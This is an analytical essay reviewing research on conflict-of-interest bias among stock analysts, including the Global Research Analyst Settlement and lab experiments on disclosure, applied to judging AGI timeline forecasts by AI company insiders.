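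At 12 of 14 large banks, buy recommendations for companies that were not clients did better than those for clients, so weak analysts at a few banks can't explain the difference. The timing is also what we would expect if banks used recommendations to support clients whose stocks were falling. In the thirty days before an underwriter's buy recommendation, the stock fell by an average of 1.6% relative to stocks of similar size. Before other banks' recommendations, it rose by 4.1%.

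In Lin and McNichols's sample, by contrast, buy recommendations from lead underwriters did about as well as those from unaffiliated analysts. Lin and McNichols studied companies that were already publicly traded, so outsiders knew more about them. They also counted returns only while a recommendation was in force. They suggest that affiliated analysts' better access to information may have offset their bias. Both studies found that affiliated recommendations were more optimistic, but their results differ on how much investors lost by following them.

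Lin and McNichols found that, in the year after an offering, stocks fell by about 0.65% relative to similar stocks in the three days around an unaffiliated analyst's "hold" recommendation. They fell by about 2.85% around a lead underwriter's "hold". Investors seem to have understood that underwriters' analysts often said "hold" when they meant "sell".

The frequencies of the ratings support this reading. Before the offerings, only 20% of underwriters' ratings were hold or worse, compared with 39% of unaffiliated ratings, so a hold placed a company much lower among underwriters' ratings than among unaffiliated ones. Lin and McNichols think that affiliated analysts avoided "sell" to keep clients happy. They argue that if companies had merely picked banks with optimistic analysts, investors would have discounted those analysts' buy recommendations too, which investors didn't do.

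### Analysts who were both better informed and more optimistic

A bank can also have a stake in a company because it has lent the company money. *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues, 2011), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared analysts at the lending banks with others who followed the same companies between 1993 and 2004. It scored the earnings forecasts for each company by accuracy rank, from 0 for the least accurate to 100 for the most accurate, with an average of 50.

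Analysts at the lending banks scored 1.7 points higher than other analysts after adjusting for experience, the age of the forecast and similar factors. The advantage appeared only after the bank made the loan. Lending may have given the bank private information, or the analyst may have worked harder because the bank's money was at risk.

Yet the lenders' analysts were too optimistic in judgements that were hard to check. Of these analysts, 29.8% had a recommendation more favourable than the median for the company, compared with 28.2% of the others. For long-term growth forecasts the figures were 37.1% and 35.8%. These gaps are small, but they remained significant after adjustments. Ergungor and colleagues also looked at the returns an investor would have earned by following the recommendations, and concluded that the extra optimism was unwarranted.

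This is some of the most useful evidence for judging AI insiders because it separates knowledge from bias. The lenders' analysts were more reliable than outsiders on one question about a company and less reliable on another about the same company. However, they were already optimistic before the loan. This could be because a bank has a motive to flatter a company it hopes to lend to, but the bank may also choose to lend to companies its analyst already likes.

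### Strategy or sincere belief?

All of these comparisons could be affected by selection. A company may choose the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of it, in which case the analyst would be more favourable than her peers without having distorted anything. Lin and McNichols tracked the gap in recommendations over time. On their five-point scale, it was 0.20 three years before an offering, 0.52 in the six months before it and 0.21 three years afterwards. This pattern is consistent with both bias and selection, because analysts who wanted business would be most flattering around the time of the offering, but a company would also pick the bank whose analyst liked it most at that moment.

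O'Brien, McNichols and Lin addressed the problem in 2005 by studying how quickly analysts changed their recommendations after an offering. Affiliated analysts were slower than others to downgrade a company from buy or hold, and faster to upgrade it from hold. When a company chooses a bank, it can see how favourable the bank's analyst is, but not how she will respond to bad news a year later. However, a sincerely optimistic analyst might also be slow to believe bad news.

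Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, compared analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Affiliated analysts waited 68 days longer than unaffiliated analysts before downgrading a stock, but only 8 days longer before upgrading one. They revised their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed as unaffiliated analysts, with the largest difference under three days. An analyst who couldn't take in bad news should have been slow to revise both recommendations and forecasts. However, quarterly results prompt all analysts to update their earnings forecasts, which may explain part of the similarity in timing.

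The study's main test compares two statements by the same analyst about the same company. An analyst who sincerely expects a company to do well would recommend its stock and forecast high earnings. An analyst who wants to please the company's managers would also recommend the stock, but shortly before they announce results she would publish an earnings forecast they can beat. Suppose she expects earnings of $2.00 a share. If she publishes a strong buy and a forecast of $1.95, and the company reports $2.00, the managers can announce that they beat expectations.

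Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts for about 2,500 companies from 1994 to 2002. For companies that had recently sold shares, affiliated analysts gave an average recommendation of 4.02 on a scale where 5 means strong buy, while unaffiliated analysts gave 3.87. But the affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were 7 cents a share lower on average.

Those averages could reflect different mixes of companies, so the researchers linked each analyst's earnings forecasts to the same analyst's recommendation for that stock. They used forecasts made in the eighty days before the annual results, and compared both the forecasts and the recommendations with the average of other analysts. They found no significant relationship between the two among unaffiliated analysts, but the affiliated analysts with the most favourable recommendations made the lowest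 earnings forecasts.

Sincere optimism doesn't easily explain this pattern. An analyst can honestly expect a company to have a poor year and a great future, but it isn't clear why analysts would hold that pair of views mainly when their bank has underwritten the company's shares. The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If there were no negative relationship, a result this strong would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

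Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that affiliated analysts' last forecasts before a company reported its results were more likely to be too low. In a 2007 draft of the paper, this finding varied with the type of underwriter and the years included, so I would treat it only as supporting evidence. The draft's results for long-term growth forecasts were also mixed.

The test can detect strategic distortion but can't rule it out, because a strong enough real opinion of a company will push both of an analyst's statements in the same direction even if she also distorts them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured distortion by individual analysts and found signs of strong strategic distortion in 44% to 76% of unaffiliated analysts, depending on the measure. Analysts who distorted in one period tended to do so again, so past inconsistency is a useful warning about a particular forecaster.

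Kolasinski and Kothari (2008) tested the rival explanations using mergers, in which an analyst's bank may be advising either company. When one company buys another with its own shares, the two sides agree on how many of those shares the target's owners will receive. From then on, the target's owners gain if the buyer's stock rises. Analysts at the target's bank became optimistic about the buyer only after the companies had agreed on this number. If the bank had simply hired a sincere optimist, we would not expect this timing. This is some of the best evidence that conflicts changed what analysts published, though it comes from a narrow setting.

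### Who discounted the advice

To study investors' reactions, Malmendier and Shanthikumar attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds. This method is rough because an institution can split a large order into small ones.

Large traders sold after a hold recommendation and did not react to a buy, which suggests that they treated each rating as one level lower. Small traders took the ratings literally, buying after a buy and doing nothing after a hold. They also responded more strongly to upgrades from affiliated analysts than from unaffiliated ones.

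Large traders bought when an analyst raised an earnings forecast and sold when she lowered it. Small traders tended to buy after any revision, even a downward one. An analyst could therefore use recommendations to encourage small traders and please the company, while keeping her earnings forecasts useful to the institutions that judged her work.

Research by Ljungqvist and co-authors from 2005 suggests that institutional investors restrained brokerage analysts, who had less incentive to distort their views of companies in which institutions held many of the shares. Institutions employ their own analysts, who can detect exaggeration, and their votes in the annual polls affect brokerage analysts' pay.

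But investors may know that a bias exists and still not correct for it. Although they corrected for the bias in affiliated analysts' hold recommendations, Dechow, Hutton and Sloan concluded that stock prices did not adjust for the optimism in growth forecasts. Lin and McNichols could not explain why investors corrected for one bias and not the other.

### Did optimism pay?

Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) found that analysts made more favourable recommendations when their banks stood to earn underwriting fees, but that these recommendations did not win their banks the business. Existing relationships with a company mattered more. This weakens the simplest explanation, that banks published flattering research to win fees, but it does not show that analysts were honest. A bank may have feared that criticism from its analyst would lose it an existing client. Or every competing bank may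 have offered the same praise, so that none gained an advantage.

Trading commissions may have been a stronger motive for optimism than underwriting. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) compared analysts by how their employers made money, and concluded that the wish to generate commissions drove optimism, while underwriting did not. Buy recommendations can generate more trading because any investor with cash can act on them, while sell recommendations are mostly useful to people who already own the stock. If this is right, unaffiliated analysts are biased too.

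Agrawal and Chen criticise earlier studies for looking only at existing underwriting relationships, because an unaffiliated analyst's bank may also have a reason to please a company it would like as a client. They also counted other services banks sell, such as merger advice. The 2007 draft by Malmendier and Shanthikumar supports their concern about prospective clients, since the most favourable recommendations came from analysts whose banks were about to underwrite an offering and the least favourable came from firms that never underwrote any.

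As with AI insiders and outsiders, the gap between the two groups of analysts measures only the difference between their biases. If unaffiliated analysts are also too favourable, an investor who corrected affiliated analysts' ratings by the 0.36-point gap in Lin and McNichols's pairs would still be too optimistic.

Hong and Kubik (2003) found that accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but that among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones had better career outcomes. For analysts who covered their own bank's underwriting clients, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1999) found that the accuracy of an analyst's earnings forecasts affected whether she kept her job, while the returns on her recommendations did not. If so, analysts had a direct reason to take more care with their earnings forecasts than with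 their recommendations.

Xing and Li (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, studied analysts who combined a relatively high recommendation for a company with a relatively low earnings forecast. Their forecasts for those companies were less accurate, but the practice helped them stay at their firm or avoid moving to a smaller one. Reputation can't do much to keep forecasters accurate if their employers reward something other than accuracy.

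### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AGI forecasts are usually long-range and loosely defined, so they are more like stock recommendations than earnings forecasts. The analyst studies therefore support the prediction that an AI executive will be more biased about AGI than about next year's benchmark scores. The results for lenders' analysts suggest that a lab's staff may be the best available source on next year's models but still be too optimistic about the 2030s.

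Comparing two statements could also work for AI timeline forecasts, if the company has a reason to get the second statement right, as with a contract or a spending plan.

The size of the bias measured in stock analysts cannot be applied to AI timelines. Researchers could measure analysts' bias because companies report earnings every year, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar had more than 460,000 earnings forecasts. No AGI forecast has an outcome that everyone accepts. A gap of 0.36 points in stock ratings also cannot be converted into a number of years to add to a forecast of 2029.

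AI forecasting has no good equivalent of the unaffiliated stock analyst. Michaely and Womack could compare a bank's ratings of its clients with the same bank's ratings of other companies, which shows how similar analysts behave with and without a financial stake. The chief executive of an AI company has a stake in every forecast she makes about AGI. Outside forecasters don't, but they also lack her access to unreleased models, so a difference between their forecasts and hers could come from either the stake or the information.

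Some differences suggest that the bias in AI forecasts could be larger. An analyst risked a bonus, while a founder may have most of her wealth in one company. Analysts also faced institutions that could check their work and influence their pay, and few of the people who hear AGI forecasts can do either. But an analyst could do little to raise a company's earnings, while the head of an AI company can bring AGI closer by spending more on research. Her forecast is partly a plan, so an early date may reflect what she intends to attempt as well as what she wants investors to believe.

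The incentives for near-term forecasts may also differ. Stock analysts had little reason to inflate their forecasts of next year's earnings, because the companies wanted forecasts they could beat. An AI company raising money this year may want investors to be excited about next year's model, so it may be restrained from exaggerating only by the fact that people will soon find out whether its forecast was right.

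## The Global Research Analyst Settlement as a natural experiment, 2003 to 2025

Observational studies can't easily show that a stake changed analysts' opinions, because companies may choose banks whose analysts already like them. A better test would take the stake away from some analysts, leave it with others and compare how their ratings changed. American regulators did something close to this in 2003, when they made a group of large banks separate their analysts from their investment bankers. This agreement, the Global Research Analyst Settlement, stayed in force for more than twenty years.

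### What investigators found

Internet stocks crashed in 2000, and the next year New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Merrill Lynch's research on them. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, joined state and industry regulators in a wider investigation of the large banks. *Securities Research* (Government Accountability Office, 2012), a review by Congress's audit agency, lists the regulators' allegations that bankers helped to set analysts' pay, influenced which companies the analysts covered and implicitly promised favourable research to companies whose business the bankers wanted.

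Some of the best evidence came from the emails of Henry Blodget, who led Merrill's internet research. Merrill rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), once for the next twelve months and once for the longer term. In September 2000 Blodget published a 2-1 rating for Internet Capital Group, which invested in online businesses. The 2 meant he expected the price to rise by 10% to 20% within a year. Ten days later, with the stock between $12 and $15, he wrote in an internal email that it was "Going to 5", according to the SEC's *Complaint* against him. In November he lowered the long-term rating but left the twelve-month rating at 2.

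Blodget publicly forecast a gain of 10% to 20% while privately expecting a loss of around 60%, although he didn't say in his email how soon. He also had a financial stake, since his group's work on banking deals counted towards its pay. He estimated that the deals his group worked on in the year to November 2000 earned Merrill about $115 million.

Researchers can only infer strategic distortion from statistics, but these emails show it directly. They don't show how common it was, because investigators picked them from a much larger set. Deutsche Bank alone handed over more than 227,000 emails, according to NASAA's *Deutsche Bank Securities Inc. and Thomas Weisel Partners LLC Settle Enforcement Actions* (2004), an announcement by the association of state securities regulators.

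### What the twelve banks agreed to

Ten banks settled in April 2003, and Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners followed in August 2004. None admitted or denied the allegations. The figures below combine data from the NASAA announcement and the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003).

| Purpose of payment | First ten banks | Two later banks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
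| Penalties | $487.5 million | $37.5 million | $525 million |
| Giving up gains from the alleged misconduct | $387.5 million | $30 million | $417.5 million |
| Independent research for customers | $432.5 million | $27.5 million | $460 million |
| Investor education | $80 million | $5 million | $85 million |
| Total | $1,387.5 million | $100 million | $1,487.5 million |

Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million. Its telecoms analyst, Jack Grubman, paid another $15 million, and Blodget paid $4 million. Regulators barred both men from the securities industry for life.

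The settlement also required the banks to move analysts and bankers into separate offices, with separate managers and budgets. The banks could no longer base an analyst's pay on banking revenue, even indirectly, or on what bankers thought of her. Her pay had to depend in significant part on the quality and accuracy of her research. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help win banking clients or promote share sales to investors.

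Analysts and bankers could still discuss a proposed deal, such as whether a company was ready to sell shares, but only with a chaperone from the bank's legal or compliance department in the room. The chaperone was there to stop the banker from asking for a favourable rating.

Other terms gave investors more information. Each bank had to warn on the first page of every research report that it did business with the companies it covered. Each quarter, it had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts by name, so anyone could compare them with what happened. For five years, it had to give its customers research from at least three independent firms. An independent consultant chose these firms, according to an SEC fact sheet, so the bank couldn't pick flattering ones. Each bank also had to pay for an outside monitor to check that it complied.

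### The rules for everyone else

Other firms also faced new rules. In May 2002 the SEC approved Rule 2711 of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry self-regulatory body, and a very similar rule for members of the New York Stock Exchange. Both rules, which regulators tightened in 2003 and 2005, applied to any firm that published stock research, including the twelve banks.

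| Area | The twelve banks under the Settlement | All firms under Rule 2711, by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' pay | No direct or indirect link to banking revenue | No pay for specific banking deals |
| Winning clients and promoting share sales | Analysts can't take part | Analysts can't take part |
| Choosing which companies to cover | Bankers have no say | No express ban on bankers' input |
| Contact with bankers | Separate offices, and chaperones for talk about deals | Bankers can't approve reports but may check facts in drafts |
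| Disclosure | Warning on the first page, and analysts' records every quarter | Conflicts disclosed in reports and public appearances |
| Independent research | Free to customers for five years | None required |

In February 2003 the SEC adopted Regulation Analyst Certification, which required an analyst to certify that each report accurately reflected her personal views and to disclose whether anyone had paid her for expressing them. The rule targets strategic distortion. An analyst in Blodget's position would have had to sign a false statement, although one who was sincerely over-optimistic could sign truthfully.

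In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241 in 2015. The newer rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research at all and requires firms to set up barriers between the research and banking departments, but it doesn't require a chaperone for every conversation between them.

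### Comparing sanctioned banks with others

In a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange affects some people and not others, so the unaffected group shows roughly what would have happened without it. Here every bank faced Rule 2711 and the certification rule, but only twelve also faced the Settlement. The Settlement probably added little if analysts' bias fell by the same amount at every bank, and probably did more than the general rules if bias fell mainly at those twelve.

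Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, made this comparison with recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each recommendation was above or below the median for the same stock. If a falling market made every analyst gloomier, the median would fall too, so the shared pessimism would not look like a drop in bias. They then compared affiliated analysts with other analysts before and after the Settlement, both at sanctioned banks and at other banks. They counted analysts as affiliated if their bank had underwritten the company's shares or debt or advised it on a merger.

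Suppose that before the Settlement, affiliated analysts at both the sanctioned banks and the other banks are 0.30 points more favourable than other analysts on a five-point scale. After it, the gap is 0.06 points at the sanctioned banks and 0.28 at the others. The gap at the sanctioned banks has shrunk by 0.24 points, but 0.02 of that would probably have happened anyway, since the gap at the other banks shrank by that much. The estimated effect of the Settlement is therefore a reduction of 0.22 points.

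The actual results were similar. Bias at the sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, according to Larocque's (2017) summary of the study, and had disappeared by the end of the period. Affiliated analysts at the other banks remained strongly biased. They issued more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than unaffiliated analysts, even though Rule 2711 and the certification rule applied to them.

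This is strong evidence that something about the Settlement reduced bias. Selection can't easily explain the result, because companies still chose their banks after 2003. Selection alone should have kept affiliated analysts at the twelve banks more favourable than others.

The timing also helps to distinguish strategic distortion from sincere over-optimism. Most of the bias disappeared soon after the Settlement, as we would expect if analysts had been distorting their opinions for financial gain. The remaining bias came from analysts the banks had employed before the Settlement, while new analysts showed none. Some of the earlier hires may have come to believe their favourable opinions, or they may just have kept old habits. At banks outside the Settlement, both groups were biased.

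The twelve banks were not a random sample. Regulators sanctioned them because of what investigators found there, and the bad publicity might have led them to make their research less biased even without a settlement. But SEC staff told GAO that some other firms had adopted the Settlement's terms voluntarily. If those firms became less biased as a result, the comparison understates the Settlement's effect.

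### What else changed at the same time

Studies without a comparison group are harder to interpret, because much else was changing at the same time. Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2006) found that analysts' ratio of buy to sell recommendations, once 35 to 1, had fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003. It is hard to credit the reforms with the whole drop, because the share of buys began falling in mid-2000, soon after the stock market peaked and almost two years before Rule 2711. Buy recommendations fell faster at the Settlement banks than elsewhere once Rule 2711 took effect, but the Settlement itself came almost a year later.

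Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that many banks also replaced their five-level rating scales with three-level ones. This can make analysts look less optimistic even when none of them has changed her mind. For example, a bank might rate 100 stocks as 25 strong buys, 40 buys, 30 holds and 5 sells. It then adopts a three-level scale and tells analysts to save the top rating for their favourites. If they give it to the 25 strong buys and 15 of the buys, the share of positive ratings drops from 65% to 40%. Corwin and colleagues tested for this and found that the new scales did not explain their result.

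Kadan and colleagues compared recommendations from before September 2002 with those from then until the end of 2004. Before the reforms, affiliated analysts were more likely than others to recommend buying a stock. Afterwards the difference largely disappeared, though affiliated analysts were still reluctant to issue negative ratings. The Settlement banks did most of the investment banking in the United States, so they probably dominated the average for all affiliated analysts. Their improvement could have hidden the strong bias that Corwin and colleagues found at other banks.

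Guan, Lu and Wong (2011), who studied 1998 to 2007, found that analysts at the Settlement banks became less optimistic in their recommendations compared with other analysts, but the relative optimism of their earnings forecasts did not change. Affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts had not been noticeably too high before the reforms, so this is what we would expect if the reforms removed bias only where it existed. A general change of mood at these banks would probably have made both recommendations and earnings forecasts less optimistic.

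Barniv et al. (2009) tested whether analysts' recommendations agreed with their own earnings forecasts, using the forecasts to estimate what each stock was worth. In the 1990s, analysts tended to recommend stocks that looked expensive by this measure. The relationship weakened after October 2000, when the SEC banned companies from giving selected analysts private information, and reversed after the Settlement and the industry rules. Recommendations therefore became more consistent with forecasts, but the improvement began with a rule that did not address banking fees.

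Comparing countries can help separate the settlement's effects from those of changes that affected stock markets everywhere. Wu, Wilson and Wu, in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, compared affiliated analysts in the United States with those abroad and got mixed results. I find Corwin and colleagues' comparison within the United States the most convincing because it addresses the most rival explanations, but it is still one study.

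### Less biased research was not always better research

Recommendations can become less useful even as they become less biased. Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations became less informative to investors overall after the settlement. Positive recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. The shorter rating scales may be partly responsible, since an analyst can make fewer distinctions with three ratings than with five.

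GAO's review of ten studies found similarly mixed results. Five of the six studies of optimism found that it had fallen. But only one of three found that recommendations had become more profitable for investors to follow, and only one of four found that investors reacted more strongly to them. Guan, Lu and Wong found that investment bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts.

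Separation may have caused some of this loss, because bankers know things about their clients that analysts could no longer learn from them. The banks also lost many "all-star" analysts, those at the top of the annual investor polls, who left the industry because of the limits on pay, according to *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania. Their departure makes the fall in bias harder to interpret, because some of it may have come from replacing analysts rather than changing what the same analysts said.

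Twenty years after the Settlement, Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reported on a study of analysts' top picks. The study found that analysts were giving institutions better recommendations than before, but that individual investors, whom the Settlement's independent research and investor education were mainly supposed to help, had not benefited in the same way.

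The banks spent $460 million on independent research on the assumption that it was better than their own. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) tested this with recommendations from February 1996 to June 2003. Independent firms' buy recommendations outperformed the investment banks' by 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost eight percentage points a year. But the banks' hold and sell recommendations outperformed the independent firms' by about 4.5 percentage points a year.

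The banks' buy recommendations did worst after the market peaked in 2000, when they trailed the independent firms' by about 17 percentage points a year. Barber and co-authors concluded that the banks' analysts had been slow to downgrade companies whose prospects had worsened. Independent research was therefore most valuable during the downturn. Their data ended before the banks began giving customers independent research, so the study tested the reasoning behind this term of the settlement but not whether the term helped customers.

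### Which measures made the difference?

The twelve banks received the fines, publicity, separation, pay limits, published records and independent research as a package. Comparing them with other banks can show that the package worked, but not which parts were responsible. Corwin and colleagues think the punishment mattered most, because it gave those banks more to lose from biased research. They also suggest that the banks changed their culture, hiring or training, which would explain why new analysts showed no bias.

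The evidence against relying on disclosure and certification alone is better. Every firm had to disclose its conflicts and every analyst had to certify her views, yet affiliated analysts at banks outside the Settlement remained more biased than their peers. These measures may still have helped investors discount biased ratings, though experiments can test that more directly. They may also have kept bias from getting worse.

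Researchers disagree about how much the industry rules achieved. Chen and Chen (2009) found that after Rule 2711, analysts' recommendations depended less on how much underwriting business their employers did and more on their own estimates of what stocks were worth. Corwin and colleagues concluded that the industry rules were largely ineffective at large banks outside the Settlement. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) call the research on what changed analysts' behaviour contradictory.

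Dambra and colleagues studied a loosening of the limits on contact between analysts and bankers. In 2012 Congress let analysts take a larger part in preparing smaller companies' first share sales. Affiliated analysts then became more optimistic and less accurate about those companies. This suggests that keeping analysts out of deals reduces bias, though it doesn't show whether chaperones are necessary.

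No study has cleanly isolated the effect of publishing analysts' records or of paying them for accuracy. Both measures applied only to the twelve banks and began at the same time as the settlement's other reforms. This gap matters for AI forecasts because a company could publish its forecasting record much more easily than it could separate its forecasters from its fundraising.

The Settlement also left some incentives in place. An analyst's pay could still depend on her bank's total profits, which included banking fees. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that analysts who cover banks favour those that might hire them. Their first earnings forecast of the year for such a bank is relatively high and their last is relatively low, which gives the bank an easier target to beat. They don't do this for banks that are unlikely to hire them. The pattern became stronger after the Settlement, and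 the analysts who showed it most were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

### How the Settlement ended

General rules were expected to replace the Settlement eventually. In 2010 a federal court removed many of its terms at the banks' request, mostly where Rule 2711 had a similar provision. The court kept the separate offices, the separate research budgets and the ban on bankers choosing which companies to cover. It refused the banks' request to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone, because it thought this would undermine the separation.

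In June and December 2025 the remaining banks asked the court to end the rest of the Settlement. The SEC agreed on 5 December, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and the court later approved the change. The banks argued that Rule 2241 already dealt with the same conflicts and that the Settlement blocked harmless contact. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives some of their examples: a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or tell her that a client wanted an introduction.

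In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025) argued that the Settlement had also reduced the amount of research, saying it was no coincidence that banks had published much less since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. The departure of star analysts gives this some support. But European rules also changed how investors pay for research during those years, and Uyeda did not estimate how much of the decline the Settlement caused.

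Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that month in a *Wall Street Journal* article, "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". He defended the chaperones in particular. As an example of what could go wrong, he described an analyst who improperly helped a bank outside the Settlement compete for work on a company's initial public offering.

FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, thought the example showed the opposite. In *Time to Move On*, he pointed out that FINRA had punished that bank under its own rules. He added that analysts at several Settlement banks had broken the same rules over the same share sale, which he dated to 2014. The Settlement had not stopped those analysts, and FINRA had punished the other bank without it. Cook also noted that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms that the Settlement never covered.

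Cook's example shows that chaperones and separate offices did not prevent every violation, but they may have prevented some. We don't know how many violations there would have been without them. Cook also has a stake in the argument, since his organisation wrote the rule that replaced the Settlement.

The best evidence on the Settlement doesn't resolve the dispute. Corwin and colleagues found that the industry rules did little to reduce bias at other large banks, which supports Levitt's position. But their data end in 2009, six years before the stricter Rule 2241 took effect, so the newer rule may work better.

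The end of the Settlement creates a second natural experiment. Rule 2241 still stops the former Settlement banks from paying analysts for banking work, but the banks no longer have to provide chaperones or separate offices. If their analysts become more favourable to clients over the next few years, while analysts at other banks don't, that would be the first good evidence that those measures had reduced bias.

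## Laboratory experiments on paid advice, self-serving belief and disclosure

In a laboratory, researchers can decide at random who gets a financial stake, whereas regulators didn't choose the twelve Settlement banks at random. If advisers with a stake then give different advice from those without one, the difference can't be due to selection or inside knowledge, because nobody chose their role and both groups see the same evidence. Researchers also know the right answer, so they can measure how wrong each group is as well as how much the groups differ.

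### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines whether people make better decisions when they know about an adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full method and results.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or listeners. Advisers examined six jars of coins up close and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a listener. The listener saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then made her own estimate. The listener earned $5 if her estimate was within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if she was off by more than $5.

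In one condition, advisers were on the same pay scale as listeners, so both wanted an accurate estimate. In the other two, advisers earned more, up to $5.50, the further the listener's estimate was above the true value. Listeners in one of these conditions did not know about this incentive. In the other, they were told in large bold type, directly under the advice, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the listener's estimate was. All advisers could also earn up to $2 by privately giving the experimenters their own best estimate.

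| Average across the six jars (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
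| Listener's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers who gained from high estimates inflated their advice, and they inflated it more when listeners knew about their pay. Their advice exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser may inflate her advice because she expects the listener to discount it. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

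Listeners allowed for the conflict, but not enough. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, while the gap between the advice and the listener's estimate grew by only about $2.50. Unlike the listener in the basic cheap talk model, they knew which way their advisers wanted to push them but not how far each would go. Advice also varied much more between advisers after disclosure, so no single discount would have corrected all of it.

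One weakness of the experiment is that nearly everyone undervalued the fuller jars. Even advisers with no reason to exaggerate valued the $27.06 jar at only $18.39, so inflated advice sometimes moved listeners closer to the truth by accident. With disclosure, listeners' average estimate of $18.14 was almost exactly right because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A typical listener was still off by $6.69. When Cain instead measured errors against unconflicted advisers' estimates, disclosure still made listeners less accurate.

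A second experiment in the dissertation avoided the problem by having its 261 participants estimate something people could judge better, the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, and each listener kept the same adviser for all four. Disclosure raised the average advice from about $236,000 to $255,000. Listeners discounted the advice by about $14,000 more than without disclosure, which was again too little to offset the increase of about $19,000, and their pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a house.

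In both experiments, participants learned some of the true values as they went along, but this did not significantly help listeners. They had only two or three rounds to use what they had learned, so more rounds might have helped.

### Why a warning is not enough

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate numbers such as the population of the United States, after first giving each student a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or from someone who wanted them to answer too low. Others read that the number was random, or saw a vague warning like those that financial firms print. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

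Someone who hears "AGI by 2029" may likewise start from 2029 and adjust too little, even if she knows why the speaker would want her to believe it. A second opinion may help more than a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) identified one remedy for inadequate discounting, which was to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side.

Not every experiment has found that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge this in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, and add that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it obvious the adviser is lying on purpose, which is rarely so clear in medicine and similar fields. This objection is reasonable, although Cain helped produce the original result and so has a reputational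 stake in it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Several American laws require companies or doctors to disclose drug makers' payments to doctors. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, one such law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, but a federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can fail and weaker evidence that it usually makes things worse.

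### Lying or self-deception?

The advisers in the coin and house experiments were mostly lying. In the house experiment, those who gained from high estimates privately valued the houses at about $204,000 on average, while those paid for accuracy valued them at about $202,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The coin advisers' private estimates differed a little more between conditions, but this could also be due to chance. Even if the difference was real, it would explain at most a third of the extra inflation in their advice.

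In other experiments, a stake did change what people believed. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) separated belief from bluffing by varying when participants learned which side they were on. According to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000. The two then tried to agree on a settlement, and delay cost them both money.

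Some participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. By the time they negotiated, both groups knew their roles and had the same money at stake, so they had the same reasons to bluff. But the pairs who had known their side while reading reached fewer settlements. Autor points out that the order no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for how differently the two sides saw the case.

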